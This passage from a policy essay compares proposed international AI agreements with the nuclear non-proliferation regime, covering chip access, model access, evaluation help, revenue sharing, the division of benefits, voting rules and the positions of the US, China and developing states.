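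They are less satisfied with what they have received. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have weapons and none has set a date for giving them up. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Technology sharing has been more useful, particularly in medicine and farming, but its funding is less secure than the funding for inspections. IAEA members must contribute to the agency's regular budget, which pays for inspectors. Technical cooperation depends on voluntary contributions, and developing countries have complained about this for decades. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to allow civilian trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. This gave India much of what other states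 had received in return for giving up the option of nuclear weapons.

A club could learn from both disappointments that members will notice if inspections are compulsory but benefits are voluntary, and that a supplier reduces the value of what every member was promised when it sells to an outsider on easier terms.

Belfield expects critics to complain that his Secure Chips Agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly divides states that may have a dangerous capability from states that may not. He thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their chip imports. The comparison is partly unfair, because the nuclear treaty reserves its privileged status for states that tested a weapon before 1967, and no other state can earn it. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, any state that met the safeguards could buy the chips and let companies train frontier models with them.

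But Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. If allies decided who met the safeguards, a government that wasn't an ally might doubt that better inspections would ever get it admitted.

Plans that let frontier training continue have no obvious equivalent to Article VI. Under Trager and Belfield's plan, developer states would promise to be careful, not to stop. That may be enough, since a deployer state has less reason to want an end to frontier AI than an end to nuclear weapons. But it would want proof that developers accept the same tests they ask of others. The proposal by Trager and colleagues is weak on this point. To protect trade secrets, it would leave oversight of the leading companies to their home regulators, while smaller states could have the international organisation monitor their companies, so outside inspectors might know more about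 a startup in Ghana than about a large laboratory in California.

The two drafts that would halt development offer a stronger promise than Article VI. The United States and China would themselves have to stop training runs above 10^24 operations, and both drafts set a 120-day deadline for registering chips. But both also allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and whoever approves these exceptions could weaken the promise by granting them too freely.

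### Chips, models, evaluation help and money

Civilian nuclear technology was useful to countries that would never have built a bomb. What could a club offer countries that will never train a frontier model?

Proposed agreements usually offer **chips** in return, which suppliers can withhold. Chips suit a host state, but a country without large data centres has little use for ten thousand of them. They also have to come with inspections. The annotated draft handles this fairly well. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but the agency tracks every chip, and a state that leaves must surrender or disable its large clusters. It must also give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the nuclear treaty. The draft is stricter with chipmaking machines, where approval depends on how likely the buyer is to divert them or leave the treaty.

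Access to models would be worth more to most deployer states. The developer state would give up little by offering it, because its companies want to sell anyway. But ministries lack assurance that another government won't suddenly cut them off, as the US government reportedly did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The annotated draft doesn't give that assurance, because it would let a member use a model it had not trained only if the owner agreed.

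A club could copy the notice period from the withdrawal clause and require 12 months' warning before a government cuts off a member's hospitals or public services from an AI model. The rule would need an exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous, in which case the developer state could offer an older one in the meantime.

The third possibility is **evaluation help**. Besides monitoring companies for states that ask, as in Trager and colleagues' plan, a club could send deployer states the results of tests on the models they use. Under the annotated draft, the agency may give members a summary of its results, but it doesn't have to. Test results would be useful, though they prove less than a ministry might hope. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's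 argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill probably lacks that skill, but a model that passes may still be unable to help anyone do harm. It may know biology, for example, but be unable to guide an amateur through making a weapon. A health ministry would need somebody to explain such results.

Sharing revenue is the most direct option. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, the French organiser of the 2025 Paris summit, backed a "1% AI" scheme before the summit to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Suppose a club collected 1 per cent of $50 billion in frontier companies' sales and divided it equally among 100 deployer states. Each would get $5 million a year, about eight times the cost of a round-the-clock contact desk. The amounts are invented, but they suggest that a small levy could more than pay for every deployer's duties. Developer states would have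 to collect the money from their own companies, which would be hard for a legislature that might also be hearing from those companies about compliance costs.

Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals to pool development, in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above a second, higher threshold. A deployer state with a share in it would have a right to the laboratory's models and would not need a company's permission. But the laboratory would first have to be created, and the present leaders would have to stop competing with it.

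### Dividing the benefits

A club has to decide whether a state with few duties gets the same benefits as one with many.

Equal benefits work well for goods that are easy to share with one more country, such as test results or a warning about a flaw in hospital software. They fail for chips, because a deployer with an equal right to 40,000 chips could become an uninspected host.

Scaling benefits to duties solves that problem, since chips would go only where inspectors go. Applied to money, it has a perverse result. Suppose the club has a fund of $100 million and divides it by the number of officials each state needs to meet its duties:

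| Members | Officials each | Share of the fund for each |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 200 | $36 million |
| Two large hosts | 27 | $4.9 million |
| 100 deployer states | 1 | $180,000 |

The figure of 200 is a guess, and the others come from the earlier estimates. The two richest members would get 72 per cent of the money, while a deployer would get less than a third of what a separate desk costs. An equal division would give every member about $960,000, but it would still waste money on countries that don't need it. Dividing the fund by need, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does, would be better.

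The proposals also differ on who would pay. Under the annotated draft, all members would contribute on a scale derived from the UN's, which currently assigns about 22 per cent to the United States, 20 per cent to China and as little as 0.001 per cent to the poorest states. If the agency cost $500 million a year, the United States would pay about $110 million and a state at the lowest rate $5,000, before any floor or ceiling the council might set. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for everything. Other states would join for free but have little control over the agreement.

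### Who gets to vote

Some governments will argue that a state with light duties should also have little say. A state that trains no models can vote for an expensive test without bearing the cost, or trade its vote to a developer for aid. Developer states might refuse to join a club that other members could use against their companies. Trager and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that powerful states may stay away unless they get more influence, and list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus decisions as ways to provide it. One model they cite is the IAEA, whose board reserves places for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology.

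The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives nearly all the power to two states. The United States and China form the council, each can veto the technical body's decisions, and both must agree to any amendment. Other members may take part in debates if the council invites them. According to MIRI's 2026 summary, every member would send representatives to the division that decides which research to restrict, but either the United States or China could veto that division's decisions too. The council can admit more states later, but the draft does not guarantee that it will.

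Excluded states can reply that a state's vote should depend on what it stands to lose, even though its duties depend on what it does. A foreign model could still disable the power grid of a country with no data centre and only one official working on AI. Nordhaus's reasoning about carbon prices also applies, because a state that decides alone considers only the damage it would suffer itself.

The rules for approving exceptions show how this could go wrong. Suppose that the United States and China each want one exception to the training ban. Each exception is worth $50 billion to the country that gets it and causes $100 billion of expected harm worldwide. The two countries together suffer 45 per cent of the harm, roughly their share of the world economy. If each approves the other's exception, together they gain $100 billion and suffer $90 billion of harm. The other states suffer $110 billion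 of harm and have no vote. With these invented numbers, each power can use its veto to protect itself from the other, but both benefit from approving exceptions that harm everyone else.

The annotated draft goes nearly to the opposite extreme. Each state has one vote in the conference. The council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and no member has a veto. With everyone present, eight votes are a majority, so the elected members could order an inspection in the United States over the objections of all five permanent members. The United States and China seem very unlikely to ratify this.

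In an emergency, both drafts let the agency's director lower the compute threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the old threshold returns under Scher and colleagues' agreement if either the United States or China objects, but under the annotated draft a majority of the council can keep the lower one.

The annotated draft makes it harder to change the treaty itself, because any single member can block an amendment. Even a member with no AI industry could therefore block a reform that all the others wanted.

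A reasonable compromise might be to require separate majorities of developer states and other members, following the Montreal Protocol's model. If the United States and China are the only developers, each would keep a veto, because a majority of two requires both. But they could no longer approve exceptions for themselves on their own. The club would also need a rule for when the two groups disagree. It would be safer to keep an emergency limit in force until both groups agree to lift it, though developers would surely complain that deployers could prolong a limit without bearing the burden. A compulsory review every three months, with the evidence open to both groups, would partly answer that complaint.

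Voting rights could also vary by subject. Deployer states have as much at stake as anyone in how quickly companies must report incidents, but they have less to contribute to designing tests for new kinds of models, and many might gladly leave that to specialists. Trager and colleagues would put technical experts and civil society on the board beside governments, which could help small states that have no experts of their own.

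### What governments think of a central institution

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This position seems to rule out the agency in the annotated draft. It less clearly rules out a council on which the United States has a veto, or a certification scheme that leaves American regulators to oversee American companies.

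China has been more welcoming, at least to an institution it helps design. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. China also describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI. These positions are compatible with shared standards and help for poorer countries, but they don't show that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Belfield cites China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage as obstacles to including China in his proposed agency.

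Many developing states prefer the UN, where each has a vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In February 2026, 117 states, including China and many developing countries, voted to approve the panel's 40 members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

That vote is decent evidence that developing countries want a common institution, but the panel can only assess research, not inspect or punish anyone. Developing countries also don't all want the same thing. A Gulf state that can negotiate directly with Washington for chips needs a UN agency less than a country that no supplier is seeking as a customer.

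The permanent members of the Security Council also have less in common on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. All five wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, which made it easier to agree on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues point out that on AI, some might use an inspection body to learn about their rivals' best companies. The paper therefore leaves open whether its proposed organisation should belong to the UN. The organisation could instead be an independent non-profit, like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.

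A group of middle powers could start an organisation of that kind without a treaty and without either superpower. They could agree on standards, pay for shared evaluators and exchange warnings. But they could not promise one another American chips, and their only leverage over companies in California or Shanghai would be access to their own markets.
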